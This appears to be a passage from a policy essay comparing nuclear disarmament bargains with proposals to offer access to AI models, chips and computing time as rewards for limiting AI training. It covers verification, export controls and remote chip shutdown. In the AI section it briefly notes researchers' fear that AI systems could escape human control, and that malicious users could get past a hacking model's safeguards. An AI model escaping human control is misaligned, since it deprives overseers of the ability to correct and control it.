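An outside guarantor can take on some of the target's risk, but only if it commits to act. Pakistan signed the 2026 memorandum as witness and mediator, which did not oblige it to pay Iran or penalise a breach. On 22 June the mediators announced working groups on monitoring and dispute resolution, but the Treasury cancelled the oil licence two weeks later, before any such group could weigh the evidence. South Korea went much further in the 1990s by lending North Korea most of the money for its reactors, and South Korean taxpayers are still bearing the loss.

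Trade can help protect a deal without a formal guarantee, because companies that profit from the deal will lobby to keep it. But they first have to believe that it will last. In early July 2026, three Japanese buyers were considering Iranian crude for the first time since 2019, but they wanted a longer waiver and reassurance about the safety of their ships, according to Ammon News' *Iran exploring oil sales to Japan, buyers seek longer sanctions waiver* (2026). An Iranian official said that the voyage took too long for the existing waiver, as The Jerusalem Post's *Japan weighs first Iranian oil imports since 2019 under US waiver* reported. Days later the licence was gone. The buyers bore the risk here and could avoid it by not buying. A short, revocable reward thus discourages the companies that might have lobbied to keep it.

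### How permanent disarmament can be

Arms control scholars study the target's side of the problem, namely how far a state can make disarmament irreversible. Most now treat irreversibility as a matter of degree, since a state that scraps its weapons but keeps its factories can rearm more easily than one that scraps both. Some consider a step irreversible enough if the state could not undo it without others noticing. Iran's 2016 steps would have met this standard while inspectors had full access, and inspectors did notice each breach from 2019, but its stockpile would not meet it now.

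*The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023) argues that governments want the other side's concessions to be permanent and their own to be reversible, in case the world becomes more dangerous. Most arms control treaties therefore have a withdrawal clause like the one North Korea used to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The article compares six agreements and finds that the more flexible ones lasted longer, partly because flexibility won support at home.

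The evidence for that finding is thin. Nearly all the treaties have a withdrawal clause, so the clause can hardly explain why some last longer than others. The 2015 Iran deal had expiry dates and snapback, and it broke down anyway. Of the six, only the Biological Weapons Convention still works reasonably well, and it has no inspections. It has lasted even though the Soviet Union violated it by running a secret weapons programme until the 1990s.

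One of the six shows that governments can disagree about whether even a physical act is final. The United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 metric tons of weapons-grade plutonium by turning it into reactor fuel. The American fuel plant ran far over budget, and the Obama administration decided to dilute the plutonium and bury it instead. Russia objected that the Americans could dig it up, and later suspended the agreement. The dilution of Iranian uranium proposed in 2026 is open to the same objection.

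The physicist Pavel Podvig, interviewed for the article, thinks that limits on making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons have held because the nuclear powers do not need more of either. That means a low V in the compliance inequality. If he is right, reversibility matters most when a state still wants the bomb.

### Inspections that expose too much

The more easily a target can undo its concession, the longer inspectors have to monitor it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why the target may refuse this monitoring. In the paper's model, one state could arm and another monitors it. The monitoring state can reward restraint with a better settlement of their dispute, and it withdraws the reward if it catches the other state arming.

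The reward deters cheating only if the monitor is likely enough to notice. Suppose a secret weapons effort has a 10 percent chance of success each year, success is worth 6 to the target, the effort costs 0.2, and the target values next year's payoffs at 0.9 times this year's. Before counting any lost reward, the expected gain from cheating is 0.9 × 0.1 × 6 − 0.2 = 0.34. If the target would lose a reward worth 1, either because it is caught or because its new weapon becomes known, inspectors need about a 31 percent chance each year of catching an unsuccessful effort. If the reward is worth only 0.5, they need 73 percent. If the reward is worth 1 but a more skilled target has a 20 percent chance of success, they need 97 percent.

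The monitoring state cannot simply raise the reward to make up for poor inspections, because it would do better without the deal if it gave up more than the deal saves it in arms or war.

Closer inspection can make the inspected state less secure, because inspectors who can find hidden centrifuges can also learn where to aim missiles, how strong the army is or whom to recruit for a coup. Past some level of openness, the monitoring state would rather use this information than keep the deal, and a target that expects this will shut the inspectors out. A deal is possible only if catching cheating takes less openness than would invite attack. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security, and show that without it some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

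How severe the trade-off is depends on what inspectors have to see. Plants that make bomb material are large and few, but a state could assemble a bomb at many military bases, so a ban on assembly requires far more intrusive inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could monitor, but failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover its weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman attribute Iraq's obstruction in the 1990s to the fear that the United States would use inspections to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iran now has a similar reason to keep inspectors out of the sites bombed in 2025, because their findings would show the United States and Israel what survived.

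Two of the model's assumptions favour the sender. Inspectors may miss cheating but never accuse an innocent state, and the sender withdraws the reward only when it has caught a violation. But false alarms do happen, as with the suspected Russian nuclear test of 1997, and presidents leave deals that the other side is keeping. Both add to q, which makes the reward worth less to the target and means inspectors need a higher chance of detecting cheating.

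A permanent concession avoids much of this difficulty, because nobody has to keep inspecting a warhead that has left the country. But it may require the target to give up something useful. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states do not want arms control to limit the civilian ones. Iran can present its centrifuges as part of an energy programme, but Ukraine could not defend its warheads that way.

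### The bargains compared

| Bargain | Could the target undo its concession? | Could the sender take back the reward? | Did compliance last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 1994 | No, it could not make new warheads | Fuel and debt relief: no. Security assurances: yes, and Russia broke them in 2014 | Yes |
| Kazakhstan, 1994–95 | No | Payment for uranium: no. Assurances: yes | Yes |
| Belarus, 1991–96 | No, but it could host foreign weapons | Aid: yes, Washington stopped it in 1997 | Yes, though Russia has based weapons there since 2023 |
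| North Korea, 1994 | Yes, it restarted its reactor within months | Yes, both the oil and the unfinished reactors | Plutonium freeze held for eight years; secret enrichment began during it |
| Libya, 2003 | Mostly no | Yes, and the West attacked in 2011 | Nuclear: yes. Chemical: it hid some stocks |
| Iran, 2015 | Mostly yes | Yes, the United States did so in 2018 | Until May 2019 |
| Iran, June 2026 | Yes, it only had to leave its programme as it was | Yes, within two weeks | Nobody could verify it |

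Nuclear compliance lasted in every bargain where the target could not easily reverse its concessions, and broke down in both of the earlier bargains where it could. Whether the sender could take back the reward made less difference. Libya kept its nuclear commitments although its reward was reversible, and Ukraine kept its commitments after Russia broke its assurances. The link between irreversible concessions and lasting compliance is partly true by definition, since a country that cannot build a warhead cannot easily break a promise not to have one.

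Governments also choose which concessions to make permanent. Ukraine and Libya permanently gave up something of limited use to them, whereas Iran and North Korea had working programmes and insisted on keeping part of them. Demanding irreversible terms from Iran in 2015 might have produced no deal, as happened when Washington asked Iran to give up enrichment in February 2026.

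## What access to advanced AI could be offered as a reward

Researchers have drafted international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) that copy the NPT's basic exchange, in which states accept limits on a dangerous technology and get help with its safe uses. The researchers want limits because they fear that AI systems could help people make biological weapons or attack computer networks, or could escape human control.

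An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that computers use to turn a request into an answer. Developers set the weights through training, which for the strongest models uses many thousands of specialised chips for months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes little computing power per request, so a country can use a strong model without being able to build one. An agreement could therefore restrict training and offer inference as the reward. However, the same chips can do both, much as the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or for weapons.

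### What an agreement might ask of states

The most demanding draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers think that AI far beyond human ability could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of such systems, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

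The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than some of the best models of mid-2025 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must sit in a declared building that inspectors can enter. A developer with 16 H100s would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Governments would have to open suspected sites within 24 hours of a demand for inspection, up to 20 times a year.

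States would also have to ban some research, because better methods make a limit on training easier to evade. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² within five years, and could be trained without anyone's approval.

Belfield (2024) proposes less demanding requirements in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Governments would require companies to give notice of their largest training runs, protect their models from theft, report large data centres and share safety test results. An International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA would set the standards and check that governments enforced them. Inspections of data centres would come much later, if at all.

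Under either list, most countries would give up little today, because they have no developer near the limits. They would mainly give up the option to have one, like the American allies Volpe wants to reward for not building enrichment plants. The United States and China, whose companies train most of the strongest models, would give up far more.

### Six possible benefits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sorts the possible benefits into three groups: resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. The table divides them further.

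| Benefit | Who controls it | Cost to the giver | Worth to the receiver | How the giver could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to strong models | The developer, under its government's rules | Computing power; some risk of misuse | Immediate use, with nothing to build | Close the account |
| Computing time in foreign data centres | The operator and the host government | Chips its own developers could use | Room to run or train its own models | Cancel the rental |
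| Advanced chips | A few supplier countries until delivery, then the buyer | Scarce chips; risk of resale or secret training | Lasting capacity at home | Stop new sales; shut chips down remotely if their design allows it |
| Model weights | Anyone with a copy | Part of its lead; permanent risk of misuse | Private use and freedom to adapt the model | Withhold newer versions only |
| Training and technical help | The giver until the course ends, then the people it taught | Modest sums and experts' time | Skills that make the other benefits usable | End future courses |
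| A share of income | The companies or governments that collect it | Profits or tax revenue | Money to spend on anything | Stop future payments |

### Access that stays on the giver's computers

With hosted access, users send requests over the internet to a model on the developer's machines. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a blog post about what Washington could offer other governments, lists ways to adjust this access. The United States could offer a model one to three generations behind its best, or one built for a single purpose such as healthcare. It could filter the answers, monitor how customers use the model, and limit its speed or the number of copies running at once. A government offering this reward could therefore enlarge or shrink it in small steps, which is hard to do with a reactor.

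Much of this access is already for sale. In January 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT was available in all but seven UN member states and parts of Ukraine. In the compliance inequality, a promise of something the target can buy anyway adds nothing to R, so the sender has to offer either a lower price or a better model. A lower price would matter in poor countries. Dennis and colleagues calculated that a year of a $20 monthly subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. But cheaper models would do little for the third or so of the world's people who have no reliable internet connection. A rich government would care more about models that developers do not sell to the public.

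A government with capable engineers might prefer computing time, which would let it train or adapt its own models without paying for a data centre and power supply. The operator can scale the rental up or down, check what kind of work the chips are doing, and refuse a large training run. Dennis and colleagues also suggest that several states could pool chips and allot time on them, as European governments share the particle accelerators at the physics laboratory CERN. The drawback for the receiving government is that the operator can see how it uses the machines and may object to uses that have nothing to do with safety.

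### Chips, and how a sender might switch them off

Chips are worth more than rented computing time because the owner decides what to run on them. They are also unusually easy for suppliers to withhold. Belfield points out that each export-controlled nuclear-related good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making the best AI chips depend on a single company. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The controls could also be narrow, because the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

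An embargo on new chips works gradually. If a state buys 1,000 chips a year and each lasts five years, it owns 5,000. If sales then stop, it still has 4,000 a year later and 2,000 after three years. It also falls behind states that buy each new generation, which is why Belfield thinks stockpiling would not help much. An embargo would do much less harm to a state that wanted to run existing models for a few more years rather than compete with the leaders.

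Belfield describes chips that would give the sender a quicker way to end the reward:

- A second processor on the chip could require a signed electronic certificate that the sender renews regularly. Without it, the chip would slow down or stop.
- A large training run could need electronic approval from several governments before the chips would start, which would give each of them a veto.
- Slower connections between chips could let the owner run existing models but not train large ones. A sender might sell such chips to states it would not trust with ordinary ones.
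- A chip could prove roughly where it is by how quickly it answers a coded signal, so that the seller would notice if someone had shipped it to another country.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions of these features that could withstand a capable government that feared being caught. They think refitting existing chips might take one to two years. Until then, they write, owners could probably bypass remote controls, so inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to be off.

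### What a sender cannot take back

A government that receives a model's weights can run the model privately on its own machines and alter it, including by removing its safeguards, and the giver cannot take the weights back. By the time Dennis and colleagues wrote, people had downloaded freely available models, such as Meta's Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement could stop people using models whose weights are already public, and would ban only substantial further training of them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding case by case how openly to release a model, based on how safe it has proved and who might misuse it. Governments or companies could then share the weights of more capable models when the danger was low.

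Transferring a model's weights is the closest AI equivalent of the lump sum in the previous section. It suits a concession that the target cannot undo, but most concessions in these drafts require continuing restraint. The sender still keeps some influence, because the target needs chips to run the model and will want the next version.

Teaching people is also permanent, and much less dangerous. The IAEA has long trained nuclear specialists in its member states. AI specialists may be hard to keep at home, since by one count only about a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still there in 2022. Skills are also of little use without computing power. An agreement as strict as MIRI's would limit what could be taught, because it forbids teaching banned research, so courses would have to concentrate on using AI in areas such as medicine, robotics and farming. Scher and colleagues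 point to a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, which could be a model for supporting AI researchers who lost their jobs because of an agreement.

Money is the most flexible benefit, but companies have little reason to give it away. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies promise to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a set fraction of world output. They would make the promise before they had any such profits, when it would cost them little. OpenAI began with a similar idea, capping investors' returns and giving the surplus to its parent nonprofit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap. Governments could instead tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries met the UN's aid target of 0.7 percent of national income.

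A public fund could also buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to member countries. Payments would rise with the industry's profits, and so perhaps with the number of jobs it destroyed. Shares that a country owned outright would be harder to withdraw than a yearly grant, though a host government could still freeze them, as happened to Iran's bank balances abroad.

### Proposals for tying access to compliance

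Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is the most direct copy of the NPT. Members would export large quantities of the best chips only to states that the International AI Agency had found compliant, as Article III of the NPT restricts nuclear exports to states under safeguards. A state that fell out of compliance would lose access and could regain it by correcting the fault.

Belfield would build the agreement in four phases. Suppliers would first give every advanced chip an identity number and record each transfer in a registry, which could begin with reports from six companies. They would then make each holder responsible for missing chips, with random audits. Next they would add the on-chip controls, and they would refuse chips to states outside the agency's system only in the last phase. The early phases would be useful to the United States anyway, because it already restricts chip exports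 and wants to stop smuggling.

Belfield acknowledges that the scheme would divide states into those that may hold the best chips and those that may not. Governments have long made a similar complaint about the NPT. Large buyers without strong AI rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent the division. China would probably stay outside the agency, at least at first. Belfield replies that American controls already deny China the best chips and that his version would offer a way to earn them back.

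Under MIRI's draft, members could buy chips from one another with a presumption of approval, while sales to outsiders would face a presumption of denial. Members could also keep using their large chip clusters under supervision. A state that already owns chips can do all of this now, so its reward would be an exemption from a new ban, which is closer to what Pauly calls an assurance than to a positive inducement. States with few chips would gain more, because they would get a place in a supply chain that outsiders could not enter.

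The United States and China would both have to agree to each sale of chipmaking machines, with no presumption of approval, because a country could otherwise join the agreement, build its own chip industry and then leave.

States that joined MIRI's draft agreement could lose these benefits. Inspectors could order chips switched off if they could not tell what the chips were doing, and a state that violated the agreement could lose its hardware. The draft also allows remote shutdown once the technology exists. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and ship out or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment before leaving. North Korea left the NPT with its reactor and used fuel rods, and this requirement is meant to prevent the AI equivalent. It would also make joining riskier for a government that doubted its partners.

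*Sharing the AI Windfall* deals more directly with rivals. It distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which strengthens the receiver against the giver. Money or monitored access might persuade a small state to join a safety coalition. To get China to stop its most advanced work, the United States might have to share control over its own systems, because China would otherwise fear giving up its programme in return for access that the United States could cut off. The post also suggests that the United States could give competitors AI tools useful mainly for defence if they stop certain high-risk development and do not steal American model weights.

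Some people favour sharing AI's benefits as a matter of fairness rather than as a reward. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is based on fairness to the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. It combines redistribution of AI's gains, transfer of technology and skills, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities spreading. A government that regards access as its fair share will see a cut-off as theft, while the sender sees it as the end of a reward. Libya and the United States had a similar disagreement in 2009.

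Dennis and colleagues raise two further objections. Sharing technology could narrow the gap between a leader and a laggard, tempting the laggard to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Powerful states could also create the reward themselves, by restricting a technology that would have spread through ordinary trade and then offering to ease the restriction in return for concessions. This worry is not purely hypothetical, because chip controls already exist. Sanctions relief is a similar kind of reward, since it also eases a restriction that was imposed in the first place.

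### Bargains over chips and models since 2025

The closest thing to a graded reward was a rule the Biden administration published in January 2025. It let 18 US allies buy advanced chips almost freely and denied them to China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes. Most other countries faced national caps of about 50,000 advanced processors, which a government could double by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so the offer was never tested.

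That same month, President Trump agreed with the United Arab Emirates on a very large AI data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to protect American technology from diversion and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The conditions on these rewards were meant to keep others from getting the chips, and neither government had to limit what AI it trained.

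Chip sales to China show how quickly the terms of access can change, though the United States asked for money and not for any restraint in Chinese AI development. In April 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier controls. In July it said it would grant them, and in August it arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200 if the United States received 25 percent, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case.

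In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chip could be tracked or shut down from abroad, which Nvidia denied, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Tracking and remote shutdown features that would make chips a safer reward to offer thus make them less valuable to the recipient.

Developers have also begun to choose who may use their strongest models. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards. Privileged access therefore lost much of its value within about two months, and a sender offering it as a lasting reward would have to keep providing newer models. Britain's AI Security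 Institute also had special access in July, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 with its safeguards against hacking switched off, but it received this access as an evaluator and not in return for a commitment.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", an agreement that Britain will seek when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Only beneficial use leaves obvious room for an offer of access, and the list does not make any benefit conditional on the other three subjects.

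## Whether AI access would keep states in compliance

No government is known to have limited its AI development in return for access to someone else's, so the evidence has to come from the nuclear bargains and from changes in access to American chips and models since 2025.

### Rivals that build their own models

Restraint by the United States and China matters most. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next developer would need a couple of years.

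China already has strong AI models. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Epoch AI puts the gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best closed ones at about four months since January 2026. A Chinese ministry that accepted access to the best American model would gain a few months of progress, and would have to send its questions to American computers.

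Chips should be worth more to China, because its developers have far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

China is unlikely to accept limits on AI training in exchange for Nvidia's H200 chips, because it turned most of them away when they came without any limits on its AI development. The United States eased its policy on the H200 in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. The Chinese government then restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and Nvidia had stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

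Chinese companies wanted American chips more than their government did. Several large internet firms had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended in October. Solingen would advise rewarding the groups that want foreign trade, but in China the government controls imports.

Countries without frontier developers respond differently. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, much of which depends on American chips. When Washington announced new chip restrictions in November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister told data-centre operators to comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Days earlier, Malaysia had said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of powerful chips (박, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, iNews24,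 2026). Access to chips gives Washington influence over Malaysia. So far it has used that influence to control who else uses the chips, and has not asked Malaysia to restrain its own AI work.

### Withholding access from a violator

A sender has to detect a violation before it can punish one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews methods for detecting violations. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, but most of the other methods need years of development. A state could also split a banned training run among several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres too.

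One of the methods, a version of the slower chip connections that Belfield describes, would reduce the conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors would arrange chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside, so that the groups could not train a model together. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code or the data, though they would still have to find every group of chips.

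A violator may also get AI access from another source. Chinese companies had been getting round American export controls by renting time on chips in foreign data centres. The United States adopted a broad rule against this only in November 2026, four years after its first major chip controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold for "significant" is roughly the power of 760 Nvidia H100 processors.

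A violator that lost its account with an American developer could often download a free open-weight model about four months behind the frontier. Similarly, according to a Belfer Center policy brief, Washington can do less to enforce nonproliferation through trade as the American share of the nuclear reactor market shrinks. Advanced chips come from far fewer companies, so a chip embargo would hurt a violator much more than a closed account would, at least until China can export comparable chips in large numbers.

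### What stays behind after a cut-off

The United States gave Iran civil nuclear help from 1957 to 1979, including a research reactor in Tehran. Iran kept the reactor after the alliance and the help ended. Between 1988 and 1992, Iran secretly separated plutonium from material irradiated in it, according to the political scientist Fuhrmann in *Iran's Nuclear Program*. North Korean scientists likewise kept the skills they had learned in the Soviet Union, as did South African scientists trained in the United States.

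Copied model weights, trained engineers and delivered chips would also stay in the country, but the chips' owner will eventually want new ones. The November 2026 rule relies on this, since Washington could not switch off chips already delivered. It gives data centres that already provided large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

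The threat of an embargo is strong against a Malaysian operator that plans to expand, but weak against a government that has decided to break an agreement. A training run takes months and chips last for years, so the government might already have the model it wanted by the time the embargo hurt.

### Whether the reward spreads the danger

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. States that received civil nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. Fuhrmann's later book, *Atomic Assistance*, reached the same conclusion with data going back to 1945. Its clearest case is India, which made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian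 use.

The finding does not prove that the help caused the programmes. In another study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that suppliers helped their allies and the enemies of their enemies. A dangerous neighbour may lead suppliers to help a state and also lead that state to want a bomb, which would account for part of the link.

In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), four scholars responded to the article. Miller (2017) gave fuller counter-evidence in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counting 28 states that had built, started or inherited power reactors and never pursued a weapon between 1945 and 2009. Of the 17 states that pursued a weapon from 1954 onwards, only five had begun an energy programme first, and only Argentina had a working power reactor.

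Miller argues that power reactors make a parallel weapons programme easier to detect, because they bring foreign suppliers, inspectors and spies into a country. They also make sanctions more painful, because most need imported fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors. States that wanted secrecy, such as Israel and Syria, pursued weapons without an energy programme.

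CleanTechnica's *Self-Styled “Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists” In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons* criticises Miller using his own figures, quoting his statement that a country with a power reactor, finished or under construction, is more than twice as likely to start a weapons programme in a given year. Miller finds that difference statistically insignificant, but with only 17 cases, a real effect could easily fail to reach significance.

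Fuhrmann and Miller also measured different things. Fuhrmann's agreements include training and research reactors, which leave the recipient with skills and equipment. Miller studied power reactors, which make the owner depend on foreign suppliers for decades. If both are right, hosted models and rented computing time are the safer AI rewards, because they need continuing supply and let the supplier see how customers use them. Model weights and advanced training would be more like the help Fuhrmann warns about.

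Unlike a power reactor, which a country can turn into a weapon only with a great deal of further work, a model that is good at hacking is dangerous as soon as a malicious customer gets past its safeguards. Even closely monitored access therefore spreads some danger.

Fuhrmann, like Volpe, wants nuclear customers to promise not to build enrichment or reprocessing plants. A sender could similarly require countries that receive AI access not to train large models, which is the same commitment the access would be meant to secure.

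### Promising what companies own

The US government has shown that it can stop the companies that own the leading American models from serving foreigners, but making them serve a foreign state for years is harder. Dennis and colleagues list companies' reluctance to give up valuable resources or profits among the main obstacles to sharing. The Iran deal had a similar problem in 2016, when governments permitted trade but banks would not handle the payments.

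Chip companies have been much more willing to do business than the banks were. Nvidia lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200. When the recipient can pay, a government may have to do little more than issue licences and leave them in place.

Free or subsidised access would also need funding. Subscriptions for 10 million people at $20 a month would cost $2.4 billion a year at full price. If Congress had to approve that sum every year, the promise would be as vulnerable as the promise of fuel oil to North Korea was.

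### Trusting access that Washington can end

On 12 June 2026 the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Rieger, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, 2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all users (ChinaTechNews, *US Allows Release of Anthropic's AI Model Amid National Security Concerns*, 2026). Officials were worried about misuse by military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026), which were more than 100 American companies and institutions. A foreign hospital or ministry that relied on either model would have lost it even if it had broken no promise.

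Chip policy has been no steadier. Between January 2025 and November 2026, Washington tightened foreign access to American chips or models at least four times and loosened it at least four times. The November rule formally cancelled the Biden administration's system of graded access. It also required licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the grounds that they might be diverted, but exempted qualifying American-owned buyers in those countries. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted by Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, said it was the first rule they had seen from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control agency, that the bureau had not written itself.

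A government that planned its economy around American AI would have to allow for the risk of a lasting cut-off, because even a modest yearly chance of one takes away much of a reward's value.

These reversals are imperfect evidence about a future agreement, because Washington made the rules alone and had promised most of the affected countries nothing. An agreement could protect recipients better by stating the grounds for a cut-off and requiring notice. The interruptions have also been short so far, and Malaysia responded to the latest one by complying. A state with few other suppliers may accept an unreliable one.

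### The same offer to two governments

The compliance inequality shows how two governments could judge the same offer differently. Suppose an agreement limits training and denies chips to states that stay outside. V is now the value a government places on training models without limits, S is the harm the chip restrictions do to it, and R is the extra benefit of joining, such as cheaper access to strong models. As before, a government joins if p(R + S) > V, where p is its estimate of the chance that the sender will deliver. The numbers are illustrative.

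| | Middle-income state with no frontier developers | Leading AI power |
|---|---|---|
| V, value of training without limits | 2 | 20 |
| S, harm from the chip restrictions | 3 | 4 |
| R, extra benefits | 2 | 1 |
| R + S | 5 | 5 |
| p needed | Above 0.4 | No p is enough |

The middle-income state joins even if it thinks the sender is slightly more likely to break its word than to keep it, because it values the extra access more than the leading power does and gives up only the option of building something it does not have. But it can reconsider every year. If it acquires a promising developer and V rises to 4, it will stay only if p is above 0.8.

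The offer depends heavily on the chip restrictions. If outsiders could buy chips freely, S would be 0 and the state would need 2p > 2, which is impossible because p cannot exceed 1. Better open-weight models also weaken the offer. If they cut R from 2 to 1, the required p rises to 0.5.

The leading power refuses even if it trusts the sender completely. Doubling the harm from chip restrictions would raise R + S to only 9, and might also raise V by convincing the government that it needs its own industry.

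The leading power might join if V were lower. Suppose fear that a rival will pull ahead accounts for 16 of the 20. If the rival accepted the same limits and inspectors could confirm it, V would fall to 4 and the leading power would join at any p above 0.8. AI access would then be a small part of a bargain based mainly on mutual restraint. But a government that wants the lead for its own sake might value unrestricted training even more once its rival had stopped.

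### Sharing with and without conditions

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) object to treating access as a bargaining tool. They expect sharing that serves American or Chinese strategy to deepen other countries' dependence. Their distrust has precedent, since poorer countries have supplied genetic material for medical research and usually received little of what came from it, such as pandemic products. They propose that governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America bargain for access together, and suggest that India could use its large market to demand strong models and the means to build its own.

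Supporters of conditional AI sharing start from safety. Dennis and colleagues list participation in common safety standards as one reason a leading state might share. Scher and colleagues would encourage countries to join their agreement by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would turn to sanctions and visa bans if that failed. Supporters argue that a benefit every state receives anyway cannot reward the ones that comply.

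The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Wiaterek and Snoeij both contributed to the later framework by Adan and colleagues, which calls for fair distribution "under conditions of safety", so they can accept a condition that makes access safer while rejecting one that secures loyalty or market share for the supplier. Their suspicion of suppliers' motives is reasonable. Suppliers used civil nuclear help largely to strengthen ties with friendly states, and the conditions Washington has attached to chips so far have served its own commercial and security interests.

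A sender could give everyone some access, for instance in medicine and education, and reserve chips and the strongest models for states that comply. In the example, the p that the middle-income state needs to join would rise from 0.4 to 0.5 if it received half of R unconditionally, and to about 0.67 if it received all of R. The sender would therefore keep much of its influence, but only through the chip restrictions on outsiders, which the excluded states are unlikely to consider fair.
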